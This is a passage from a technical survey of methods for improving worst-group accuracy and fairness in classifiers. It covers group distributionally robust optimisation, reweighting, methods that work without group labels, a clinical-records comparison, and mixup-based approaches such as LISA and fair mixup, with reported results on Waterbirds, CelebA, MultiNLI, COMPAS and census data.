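The standard algorithm for neural networks is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, in the version of Sagawa and colleagues. "Distributionally robust" means that the classifier should do well on any mixture of the groups, whatever their shares. The hardest mixture consists entirely of the worst-off group, so this goal is the same as the minimax one. Thinking in mixtures is useful because a program can shift the shares gradually during training. Write q_g for group g's weight, with all the weights adding up to one. Each step does the following:

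1. The program picks a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draws a training case from it.
2. It multiplies the group's weight q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. It divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It moves the network's weights against the gradient of the case's loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

In practice each step uses a small batch, which can include several groups. Suppose a batch covers two groups with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, equal starting weights and η = 1. The program multiplies the first weight by exp(0.2), or 1.22, and the second by exp(0.8), or 2.23:

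0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61 and 0.5 × 2.23 = 1.11

Dividing by their sum, 1.72, gives new weights of about 0.35 and 0.65. The network then takes a gradient step on 0.35 × loss₁ + 0.65 × loss₂. If the losses stayed the same for five such steps, the second group's weight would reach 0.95. Normally the larger weight causes that group's loss to fall, and the weights settle or shift back.

An earlier version of the algorithm trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings. For the version with gradual updates, they proved that if the loss is convex, the average of the models over T steps approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. The extra computation added less than 5% to training time. The weights cannot become negative, unlike those in training with a limit on the gap.

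### Why large networks defeat it

Group DRO responds to differences in training loss between groups, but a large network can fit almost every training case and still fail on new ones from small groups. Once every group's training loss is near zero, there is almost no difference left for the algorithm to correct.

Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways to stop the network from fitting every training example. One was a penalty on large weights, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives accuracies on new test cases.

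| Training | Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
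| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds but made little difference on the other two tasks. When a strong penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting every training example, ordinary training fit the small groups poorly and often did worse on them than before, while group DRO still fit them well. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped the language model but the strong penalty did not.

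Some of the differences in the table overstate group DRO's advantage, because regularisation made the ordinary network perform worse. In a fairer test, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. The method became known for these gains of roughly 10 to 40 points. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

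Even a regularised network generalises less well to small groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the group's number of training cases. With C = 2, their best setting on Waterbirds, the group of 56 waterbirds on land gets an extra 0.27, whereas a group of 3,000 would get 0.04. The method then treats the small group as the worst off until its training loss is well below the others'. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

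### A ceiling on every group's error

Diana and colleagues treat the minimax problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator first weights each group by its share of the data. In each round, the learner trains a complete model on the weighted data, and the regulator multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its error, as in group DRO. The final classifier uses one of these models, chosen at random, for each case, so the usual objection to random decisions applies.

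With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the worst group's error within ε of the best possible value. For four groups, that means about 280 rounds for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 6,900 for 1 point. The guarantee requires a learner that always finds the best model for the weighted data. Linear regression meets this requirement, but classification usually relies on a smooth substitute for the error count. Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a "principled heuristic" in that case.

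A second algorithm lets the developer trade worst-group error against average error:

minimise over h: average error(h)

subject to: err_g(h) ≤ γ for every group g

The regulator now gives each group a multiplier λ_g and updates it as in the Lagrangian method, so λ_g rises while the group's error exceeds γ and otherwise falls back towards zero. The learner weights each group by its share of the data plus λ_g, so no group's weight falls below that share.

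In the one-weight example, a ceiling of 1.45 on each group's loss gives w = 0.5. Group 1's loss is 0.25 and group 2's is 1.45, for an average of 0.49. Group 2's loss falls by about three-fifths as much as it would under full minimax training, while group 1's loss rises by much less than it would under that training.

A ceiling also makes sense for false-positive rates. Pure minimax training is unsuitable for them because a classifier that always predicts "negative" has no false positives in any group. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false-positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and eliminating false positives raised the error to 44%.

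Diana and colleagues also compared minimax solutions with the equal-error solutions that Agarwal and colleagues' method produces. On COMPAS, with groups by race and groups by sex protected at the same time, the minimax model's highest group error was about 32.5% and its lowest 29.5%. The equal-error model was wrong on 38% to 39% of every group, so every group was worse off. Adding mistakes for the better-off groups would have equalised the errors at about 32.5%, but the equal-error algorithm found no such solution among its linear models. On hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalising the errors raised those for autumn and winter to the level of the worst seasons and lowered the error for no season.

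Both comparisons report errors on the training data. On two larger datasets, Diana and colleagues held out a quarter of the cases and found errors similar to those in training. In the dataset of network connections, the highest group error was 0.22% on the training data and 0.29% on the held-out data. Diana and colleagues used linear models, which cannot memorise the training set as Sagawa and colleagues' networks did.

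### When reweighted ordinary training gives the same answer

If minimax training ends up weighting the groups, a developer might hope to choose the weights in advance and train normally. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) worked out when this is possible. They proved that at any minimax solution, even a local one, some set of non-negative group weights makes the gradient of the weighted loss zero. Otherwise, a small step in some direction would lower every group's loss at once, and the solution could not be the best one nearby.

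When the losses are convex, a zero gradient means a minimum, so ordinary training with those weights also finds the minimax solution. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, so the minimax solution may instead be a maximum of the weighted loss. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two groups whose losses are essentially tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w). The larger of the two is lowest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. With equal weights, the gradient is zero at that point, but the average loss falls in both directions, to 0.48 at w = 1 or w = −1, so ordinary training would move away from the minimax solution. They suspect that this rarely happens in very large networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be flat or curve upwards around the solutions that training finds, but they say this needs more evidence.

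Even where suitable weights exist, nobody knows them beforehand, because they depend on the losses at the solution. The obvious guess is to give each group equal total weight, which Sagawa and colleagues tested by drawing training cases from every group equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training.

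Słowik and Bottou's larger concern is which losses to compare in the first place. If one group's data came from bad cameras, its loss will be high under any model, and minimax training will sacrifice the other groups for tiny gains there. They recommend subtracting a calibration term r_g from each loss:

minimise over h: the largest value of loss_g(h) − r_g

A natural choice for r_g is the lowest loss a model can reach when it serves group g alone. In the one-weight example, these terms are 0 and 1.2, and the solution is w = 0.5, the same as with a ceiling of 1.45. Słowik and Bottou also proved a converse, that any local minimum of a weighted average loss is a local minimax solution for some choice of calibration terms. Choosing these terms therefore means deciding what outcome is acceptable for each group, which the algorithm cannot do.

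They advise training a model on each group separately before using DRO. If even that model performs unacceptably on its own group, there is no point in using DRO, and the developer should find out whether the data or the type of model is at fault. If the separate models are good enough, the developer can use DRO to look for one model that does almost as well on every group. In an artificial example with a linear classifier, DRO raised the minority's accuracy from 58% to 82% and lowered the majority's from 97% to 83%.

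### A parity penalty as a form of group DRO

Different settings of one formula can produce either worst-group training or a parity penalty, as Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) show in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*. Their method, FairDRO, compares groups only among cases with the same true label. For each label, it lets the group weights move away from equality by an amount that a parameter ρ controls, and it allows negative weights. An earlier theorem says that the highest weighted loss is then

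average of the groups' losses + √(ρ × variance of the groups' losses)

The second term penalises differences between groups. Jung and colleagues proved that, when the loss is a count of mistakes, penalising these differences for every label is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to penalising the gaps in accuracy that equalized odds forbids.

With two groups, the weights are (1 + √ρ)/2 for the worse-off group and (1 − √ρ)/2 for the other. Take losses of 0.2 and 0.8 again:

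| ρ | Weight, better-off group | Weight, worse-off group | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 1, FairDRO takes the worse-off group's loss for each label and minimises the average over labels, whereas Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss of the single worst combination of label and attribute. When ρ is above 1, the better-off group's weight is negative, so training can improve its objective by raising that group's loss. Jung and colleagues accept negative weights because FairDRO pursues parity, but with two groups, a developer who wants to help the worst-off group should keep ρ at 1 or below.

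### Training without group labels

All of these methods require a group label for each training case. Where the law or privacy concerns prevent this, a developer can try to protect every group above a certain size. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, call this α-sized worst-case fairness, where α is the smallest share of the data a group can make up and still be protected.

Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and every group has at least 100 members. No group's average loss can exceed the average of the 100 largest losses in the whole dataset. Lowering that average therefore lowers an upper limit on every group's loss, regardless of which cases belong to it. The limit may be loose, since the 100 hardest cases may have little in common besides being hard, and some may be mislabelled.

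Developers can sometimes estimate α without learning anybody's group. In Li and colleagues' example, each participant flips a coin and tells the truth about their sex if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. No single answer reveals much about a participant's sex, but the answers together give an estimate of the female share. If 40% of the answers are "female", the true share is about 2 × 40% − 50% = 30%.

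Methods differ in how they weight the hard cases:

- Training only on the largest losses ignores most of the data at each step. Li and colleagues found that this harms the model when α is small.
- A method by Hashimoto and colleagues counts only losses above a threshold, which the developer has to tune.
- Blind Pareto fairness, by Martinez and colleagues, protects the worst possible group above a minimum size.
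- Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second network to put more weight on regions of the data where the classifier's loss is high. Unlike the adversary in adversarial debiasing, this one does not guess anyone's group.
- Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains one model and then a second that gives more weight to the cases the first got wrong.

Li and colleagues object to weighting cases by the size of their loss, because a case can have a large loss but a zero gradient, and giving it more weight then changes nothing. Their method weights each case by how closely its gradient matches the direction of the combined gradient of the highest-loss cases.

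Large losses are a good guide when they pick out a small group that the classifier gets wrong because of a spurious correlation. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 83.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which uses the group labels, still does better.

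Results on records of people are weaker. Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, place the minimax methods in a single framework. Each method minimises the worst loss over a set of possible distributions, and the methods differ in which distributions they consider. Group DRO, minimax Pareto fairness and Diana and colleagues' algorithms reweight known groups, while the first four methods in the list reweight individual cases. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that these methods give outliers too much influence, because they usually set no explicit limit on how far the weights may depart from the real data and because they train on smooth losses that rise steeply for badly misclassified cases.

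Their alternative, SPECTRE, is not limited to reweighted versions of the training data. It passes the inputs through random sine and cosine functions and allows any distribution for which the average outputs stay close to those on the training data. Two settings control how fast the functions oscillate and how far the averages may move. SPECTRE then finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over these distributions.

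They tested it on predicting income and employment from census records in 20 US states, with groups by race and by race and gender together. SPECTRE had the highest worst-group accuracy on average and varied least between states, even compared with methods that had the group labels. Several of the reweighting methods did very badly in some states. On COMPAS, however, no method improved on plain logistic regression for the worst-off racial group:

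| Method | Uses group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no | 66.9% | 59.5 ± 9.3% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' method | no | 51.7% | 36.6 ± 17.3% |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | no | 68.1% | 55.3 ± 19.6% |
| Blind Pareto fairness | no | 58.6% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |
| SPECTRE, best of four tuning rules | no | 67.6% | 59.0 ± 5.9% |
| Minimax Pareto fairness | yes | 66.9% | 59.5 ± 9.3% |
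| Diana and colleagues' ceiling method | yes | 66.9% | 59.5 ± 9.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | 67.1% | 56.6 ± 10.3% |

The results vary so much across ten random splits that most of these differences mean little. Barrainkua and colleagues use Słowik and Bottou's test to explain the lack of progress. Their type of model predicted poorly for most racial groups even when trained on one group at a time, so a shared model had little room to improve. The comparison may also be unfair to the rival methods, because all the neural networks were trained for 1,000 passes, and Sagawa and colleagues had found that long training can cancel group DRO's advantage.

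### When a group's own cases change

Group DRO prepares a classifier for changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that each group's training cases represent the group well, which is doubtful for a group with a few dozen cases. Jo and colleagues tested cases where this assumption fails. In one, none of the blond men in CelebA's training set wore glasses, but all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data.

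Their method adds one step to group DRO. Before each update, it shifts the model's internal representation of each case a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the shifted version. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, so cases from small groups can move further. This raised worst-group accuracy on the altered CelebA to 72.1% and lowered average accuracy by about one point. In a Waterbirds test where the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds at test time, the gain was only two points, from 91.7% to 93.7%.

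Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, shift the inputs rather than the representation. They used the Adult dataset with six groups, one for each combination of three racial categories and two income levels. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, but the test data kept the natural proportions. Over ten seeds, worst-group accuracy was 8% for ordinary training, 3% for a robust method that ignored the groups, 56% for group DRO (standard deviation 4 points) and 61% for their method (standard deviation 6 points). Most of the improvement therefore came from using the groups.

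### A large test on clinical records

The most discouraging evidence comes from medicine. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used records from three databases for five prediction tasks. For 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals, they predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. For 21,139 and 30,680 intensive-care patients in two other databases, they predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They grouped patients separately by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

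Pfohl and colleagues used ordinary training on all patients together as the baseline. They compared it with training separate models for each group, sampling equally from the groups, choosing the model with the best worst-group result on validation data, and five versions of group DRO. They measured the loss, the AUC and the calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted and observed risk.

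Medical data make it hard to tell which group is worst off. In hospital, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a log loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger, even though it would be equally uninformative about both. This difference alone would make group DRO on the raw loss concentrate on the older patients. One of the five versions therefore subtracted the part of the loss that comes from the outcome's frequency. Another used each group's AUC to decide which group to weight more heavily.

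On deaths at Stanford, the baseline had an AUC of 0.827 overall, with 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and between 0.73 and 0.89 across age groups. There was thus room to improve, but hardly anything did:

- Equal sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, from 0.0065.
- Separate models reduced it by about 0.003 for the two youngest age groups.
- Choosing models by their worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007, but it did not raise the worst group's AUC and it made calibration worse overall.
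- Group DRO slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. With groups by age, it tended to make the loss, AUC and calibration worse, particularly for younger patients.

No method improved on the baseline in predicting readmission. On the two intensive-care tasks, the baseline was best overall, for the worst-off group, and for each group separately. Pfohl and colleagues also found that the simpler alternatives typically did better than group DRO and needed less tuning.

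The clinical study's results may differ from Sagawa and colleagues' because its models fail for a different reason. In Waterbirds, the network misclassifies a few birds because they appear against unusual backgrounds, and the groups separate those birds from the rest. Grouping patients by age or sex alone doesn't isolate those a model misclassifies because of a spurious correlation, and the remaining errors may come mostly from noise or too few cases. A lack of regularisation is unlikely to explain the difference, because all the models in the clinical study used early stopping.

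Pfohl and colleagues caution that, because they used large datasets and flexible models, they may have missed benefits that would appear with smaller datasets, simpler models or more extreme imbalance. Some groups also had so few deaths that the study could have failed to detect real improvements. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on standard training may require more patients from the groups in question, or new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. Chen and colleagues had earlier reached much the same view.

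## Mixup-style methods, or training on blends of examples

When a developer can't collect more cases from a small group, another option is to make new training cases out of the existing ones. Mixup does this by averaging pairs of cases. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed it as a general way to make networks more accurate, with no reference to groups. For two training cases i and j, the classifier trains on

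blended input = λ × xᵢ + (1 − λ) × xⱼ

blended label = λ × yᵢ + (1 − λ) × yⱼ

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 (not the multiplier from constrained training). If a waterbird has the label 1 and a landbird 0, a blend of the two with λ = 0.7 has the label 0.7, so the network should give it a 70% chance of being a waterbird. In practice, the program takes a batch, shuffles a copy of it, and blends the two with a new λ each time.

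The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half, and the developer chooses α. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. At α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most blends are close to one of the original cases. As α approaches zero, mixup turns into ordinary training, while a large α makes most blends nearly even. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, α values between 0.1 and 0.4 improved accuracy, but with large values the network could not fit the data well.

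Mixup makes training examples harder to memorise, because the network rarely sees the same blend twice. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced half the labels in a set of small photographs with random ones. A network trained without mixup learned nearly all the false labels and had a test error of 44.6%, compared with 12.7% for a network trained with mixup. This result doesn't show that mixup reduces worst-group error, because a network can still rely on a spurious correlation when memorisation is harder.

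### How a blend can cancel the background

Suppose each picture of a bird has just two features. Shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The effect of blending depends on which pictures the program pairs. In the table, λ is the weight on the first picture.

| Pair | Blended shape | Blended background | Blended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, waterbird on land | 1 | 2λ − 1 | 1 |
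| Landbird on water, landbird on land | −1 | 2λ − 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water, landbird on water | 2λ − 1 | 1 | λ |
| Waterbird on water, landbird on land | 2λ − 1 | 2λ − 1 | λ |

In the top row, an even blend has a shape of 1 and a background of 0, so the background cancels out and the shape is intact. Other values of λ leave some background, but it is equally likely to be water or land. The same is true of the landbirds in the second row, so across these blends the background does not predict the label. In the third row, the background stays fixed while the label changes with the shape, which also teaches the network to use shape.

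The last row shows what plain mixup mostly produces when it pairs different kinds of bird. Shape, background and label all change together, so the network could predict the label as well from the background as from the shape. Blending random pairs reduces the variation in background and label by the same factor and leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

### LISA

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, built a method called LISA from the two useful kinds of pair. Each training step works as follows:

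1. The program draws λ and a batch of training cases.
2. It picks a pairing rule at random. With probability p the rule is "same label, different attribute", and otherwise it is "same attribute, different label".
3. For each case in the batch, it draws a partner that satisfies the rule from the whole training set.
4. It blends each case with its partner and trains on the blends.

The developer chooses p by testing several values on held-out data. Yao and colleagues found that blending within a label helps more when the attribute has many values or is only loosely linked to the label, and that blending within an attribute helps when the link is strong. They used p = 0.5 for Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST. In Colored MNIST, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digit's colour is misleading. They used p = 1 for CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic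 or not, with eight demographic identities as attributes.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of attribute and label. Within-group mixup blends only examples that share both, and upweighting gives small groups more weight without blending.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
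| Plain mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Within-group mixup | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Plain mixup and upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Within-group mixup and upweighting | 71.6% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Plain mixup was worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA, as the bird example suggests. LISA did best on three of the four datasets and came close to group DRO on Waterbirds. Upweighting accounts for much of LISA's gain over ordinary training, though. On Waterbirds, LISA leads upweighting by 1.2 points, and on CelebA, plain mixup with upweighting comes within 1.3 points of LISA. These figures are averages over three runs. The figures for ordinary training and upweighting on Waterbirds and CelebA are identical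 to those Sagawa and colleagues had published, so they may not come from new runs.

LISA reaches these accuracies without removing all group information. Yao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the background of a Waterbirds image from the network's output. The classifier was right 95.0% of the time after the network had ordinary training and 90.3% of the time after LISA. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable because bird type and background are linked. On Colored MNIST, accuracy fell from 82.9% with ordinary training to 58.4% with LISA.

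### Blending or rebalancing?

LISA changes which examples the network trains on and also blends them. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, asked how much of the improvement comes from the choice of pairs alone.

In the Waterbirds training set, 77% of the birds are landbirds, so most birds in a batch are landbirds on land. Under the rule "same background, different bird", every one of these needs a waterbird on land as its partner. Counting both members of every pair gives the following shares:

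| Group | Share of training set | Share with same-label pairs | Share with same-background pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 38.5% | 37% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 38.5% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 11.5% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 11.5% | 37% |

Both rules break the link between bird and background before any blending. Each kind of bird is on water half the time in same-label pairs, and each background has equal numbers of both birds in same-background pairs.

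To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues selected pairs by the usual rules but added both cases to the batch unblended, then dropped half the cases at random to keep the batch the same size. They tested this on five datasets with nine seeds each. On Waterbirds, plain mixup again did worse than ordinary training, and the best form of selective mixup was no better than sampling equally from the four groups. They conclude that selective mixup's success on Waterbirds was due entirely to resampling.

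Blending within a label did help on a dataset of yearbook portraits from different decades, even though it does not change how often each label appears. The task is to classify the portraits as male or female, and accuracy is measured on the worst time period. Combining this blending with equal sampling of the labels gave the best result. Across the five datasets, resampling accounted for some or all of every improvement.

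Teney and colleagues also warn that rebalancing helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data, or if the metric treats them as if they were, as worst-group accuracy does by ignoring group size. When they sorted preprint titles into 172 subject categories, sampling every category equally did very badly because the test data were about as uneven as the training data.

Theory supports the view that blending and rebalancing can amount to the same thing, at least for the final layer of a network. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, studied last-layer retraining, in which the network's representation stays fixed and only the final layer is fitted again. They assume that each group's representations form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, that all four clouds have the same spread, and that the difference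 between the labels is the same for both values of the attribute. Both labels are equally common, and each of the two minority groups makes up a share π of the data. The average difference between waterbirds and landbirds is then

(difference due to shape) + (1 − 4π) × (difference due to background)

If 5% of each kind of bird are on the unusual background, π is 0.025 and the bracket is 0.9, so in ordinary training 90% of the background difference counts as a difference between the birds. The second term becomes zero if the developer gives more weight to the small groups, cuts every group to the size of the smallest (downsampling), or blends examples that have the same label but opposite backgrounds.

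Welfert and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, downsampling, upweighting and mixup give the same worst-group error, which is lower than that of ordinary training. The proof also assumes that the direction separating the labels is statistically unrelated to the direction separating the backgrounds. The team then retrained the last layer of real networks ten times. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was 9.9% with downsampling, 10.0% with upweighting or mixup, and 14.5% with ordinary training. On CelebA, it was 19.3% with downsampling, 21.7% with upweighting, 22.9% with mixup, and 56.7% with ordinary training.

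The three methods could still differ when data are scarce. The proven limits on sampling error for mixup and downsampling both include a term that depends on the size of the smallest group, so collecting more majority cases would not remove it. In simulations, though, all the methods settled at similar rates, but downsampling did worse with very few cases because it throws data away. The follow-up *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (2025) covers only upweighting and downsampling and notes that both depend heavily on correct group labels. LISA's pairing rules also require those labels.

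Blending may still improve the earlier layers, which compute the representation. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) cites evidence that mixup does this, although it notes that resampling often performs nearly as well as selective mixup.

### Finding pairs without group labels

*Just Mix Once*, by Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, introduces a method called JM1 that uses a network's mistakes early in training to estimate which cases belong to small groups. It borrows this step from Just Train Twice. A network learns the common pattern first, such as water behind waterbirds, so the cases it still gets wrong after a few passes are more likely to break that pattern. Just Train Twice repeats those cases in its second round of training. JM1 instead blends each of them with a correctly classified case that has the same label. In half of the passes every blend weight is equally likely,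 and in the other half the weights are meant to favour the misclassified case.

Worst-group accuracies on the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used were:

| Method | Group labels for training cases | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| JM1 | no | 87.5% | 83.3% | 72.5% |
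| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

JM1's lead over Just Train Twice on Waterbirds is smaller than the difference between two published figures for Just Train Twice, one of which is the 83.8% reported by Jo and colleagues. JM1's main advantage may be that it has no repetition rate to tune. When Giannone and colleagues gave both methods the true minority cases instead of the estimated ones, JM1 reached 85.6% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice fell to 57.2%, probably because it repeated the minority cases too often.

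Both methods normally need group labels for a small validation set, to decide when to stop the first phase. Giannone and colleagues tried JM1 on Waterbirds without these labels. Worst-group accuracy was 72.9% when the first phase lasted 20 passes, 83.0% with 40 and 82.2% with 60. After 40 passes, the program had flagged 268 images, of which only 115 showed a bird on the unusual background, and it had missed another 125 such images. The pairing evidently doesn't have to be very accurate to help. However, a developer without group labels would not know that 20 passes was too few.

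Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller developed a similar method for language models, InterpoLL, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025). A small, weak model is trained first, and the cases it gets wrong count as the minority. The main model then computes a representation for each majority case and mixes in that of a minority case with the same label:

new representation = (1 − λ) × (majority case) + λ × (minority case)

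Here λ is between 0 and 0.5, so the majority case always has at least half the weight. Minority cases stay as they are. For instance, if most harmless comments in the training data mention men, the program adds features of harmless comments that mention women to those that mention men.

On CivilComments, InterpoLL raised minority accuracy from 63.5% to 73.9% and lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 84.7%. Group DRO, which had the group labels, reached 69.5% minority accuracy. On FDCL18, another text dataset, InterpoLL raised minority accuracy from 35.6% to 61.2%, compared with 57.3% for group DRO. These are averages over five seeds. The method also helped larger models. For one with three billion parameters, it raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 77.3% on five test sets designed to break such shortcuts or drawn from other sources.

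Korakakis and colleagues argue that reweighting mostly improves the final layer and leaves the representation close to what ordinary training produces, whereas blending changes the representation. That would fit Welfert and colleagues' finding that the methods are interchangeable when only the last layer can change. But InterpoLL also exposes the network to minority features far more often than ordinary training does, so a comparison like Teney and colleagues' would be needed to tell how much the blending adds.

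### Fair mixup and the path between two groups

In *Fair Mixup*, Chuang and Mroueh (2021) train the classifier on the original cases and labels as usual, and use blends only to calculate a penalty. They designed the method because a parity penalty can work on the training data but fail on new cases.

Take one person from each group and blend them in proportions that shift gradually from all of the first to all of the second. Doing this for many pairs gives a path between the groups. Let μ(t) be the classifier's average prediction at point t on the path, with group 0 at t = 0 and group 1 at t = 1. The demographic-parity gap in average scores is then the difference between the two ends:

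gap = |μ(1) − μ(0)|

Fair mixup penalises all movement along the way:

penalty = ∫₀¹ |dμ(t)/dt| dt

Suppose the average prediction is 0.30 for group 0, rises to 0.50 halfway along the path, and falls to 0.32 for group 1. The gap is only 0.02, but the penalty is the rise plus the fall, 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38. The penalty can never be smaller than the gap, so reducing the penalty to near zero also reduces the gap to near zero. To save time, the program uses only one point on the path per batch, where it calculates how the prediction would change with a small step towards the other group and averages this over the pairs. For equalized odds, the method uses a separate path for each true label.

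The argument for why this should carry over to new data is that a classifier whose average prediction is flat along the whole path is less likely to develop a gap between the groups when the sample changes. Without that flatness, a flexible network can match the two groups' averages on the training cases while its predictions vary widely along the path between the groups, so the averages may no longer match on a new sample of people. Chuang and Mroueh also solved a simple linear case. There, a penalty on the gap alone discourages the classifier from using one direction, the line between the two groups' average representations, while fair mixup discourages every direction in which the average representation moves along the path.

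"Fair Mixup: Fairness via Interpolation" compares fair mixup with ordinary training, adversarial debiasing and a direct penalty on the parity gap. The tests used Adult, three tasks on CelebA, and 22,835 online comments mentioning Black or Asian people. The paper plots each method's average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, against its parity gap. On test data, fair mixup had the best trade-off for demographic parity in every task. For equalized odds on Adult, it was only slightly better than the direct penalty, and about equal to it when the gap was measured in yes-or-no decisions at nine thresholds.

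The results on the Adult training data support the explanation. The direct penalty had the better trade-off there, so fair mixup's advantage on the test data must come from generalising better, not from fitting the constraint more closely. *AFed* (2025) applies the same idea to training spread across many devices or organisations that do not share their data. It blends real and synthetic cases from two groups and requires the prediction to stay constant as the proportions of the blend change.

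Fair mixup aims to reduce a parity gap, not worst-group error. Chuang and Mroueh report no separate error for either group, so readers can't tell from their plots whether levelling down occurred.

### A test with up to 81 groups

Fair mixup's original experiments each compared two fairly large groups. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, tested it on many overlapping groups, some of them tiny. They predicted employment and income from US census surveys, with 40 datasets per task, one for each combination of ten states and four years. They grouped people by race, by disability, and by both together. This gave up to 81 groups at once, the smallest with about 30 members on average.

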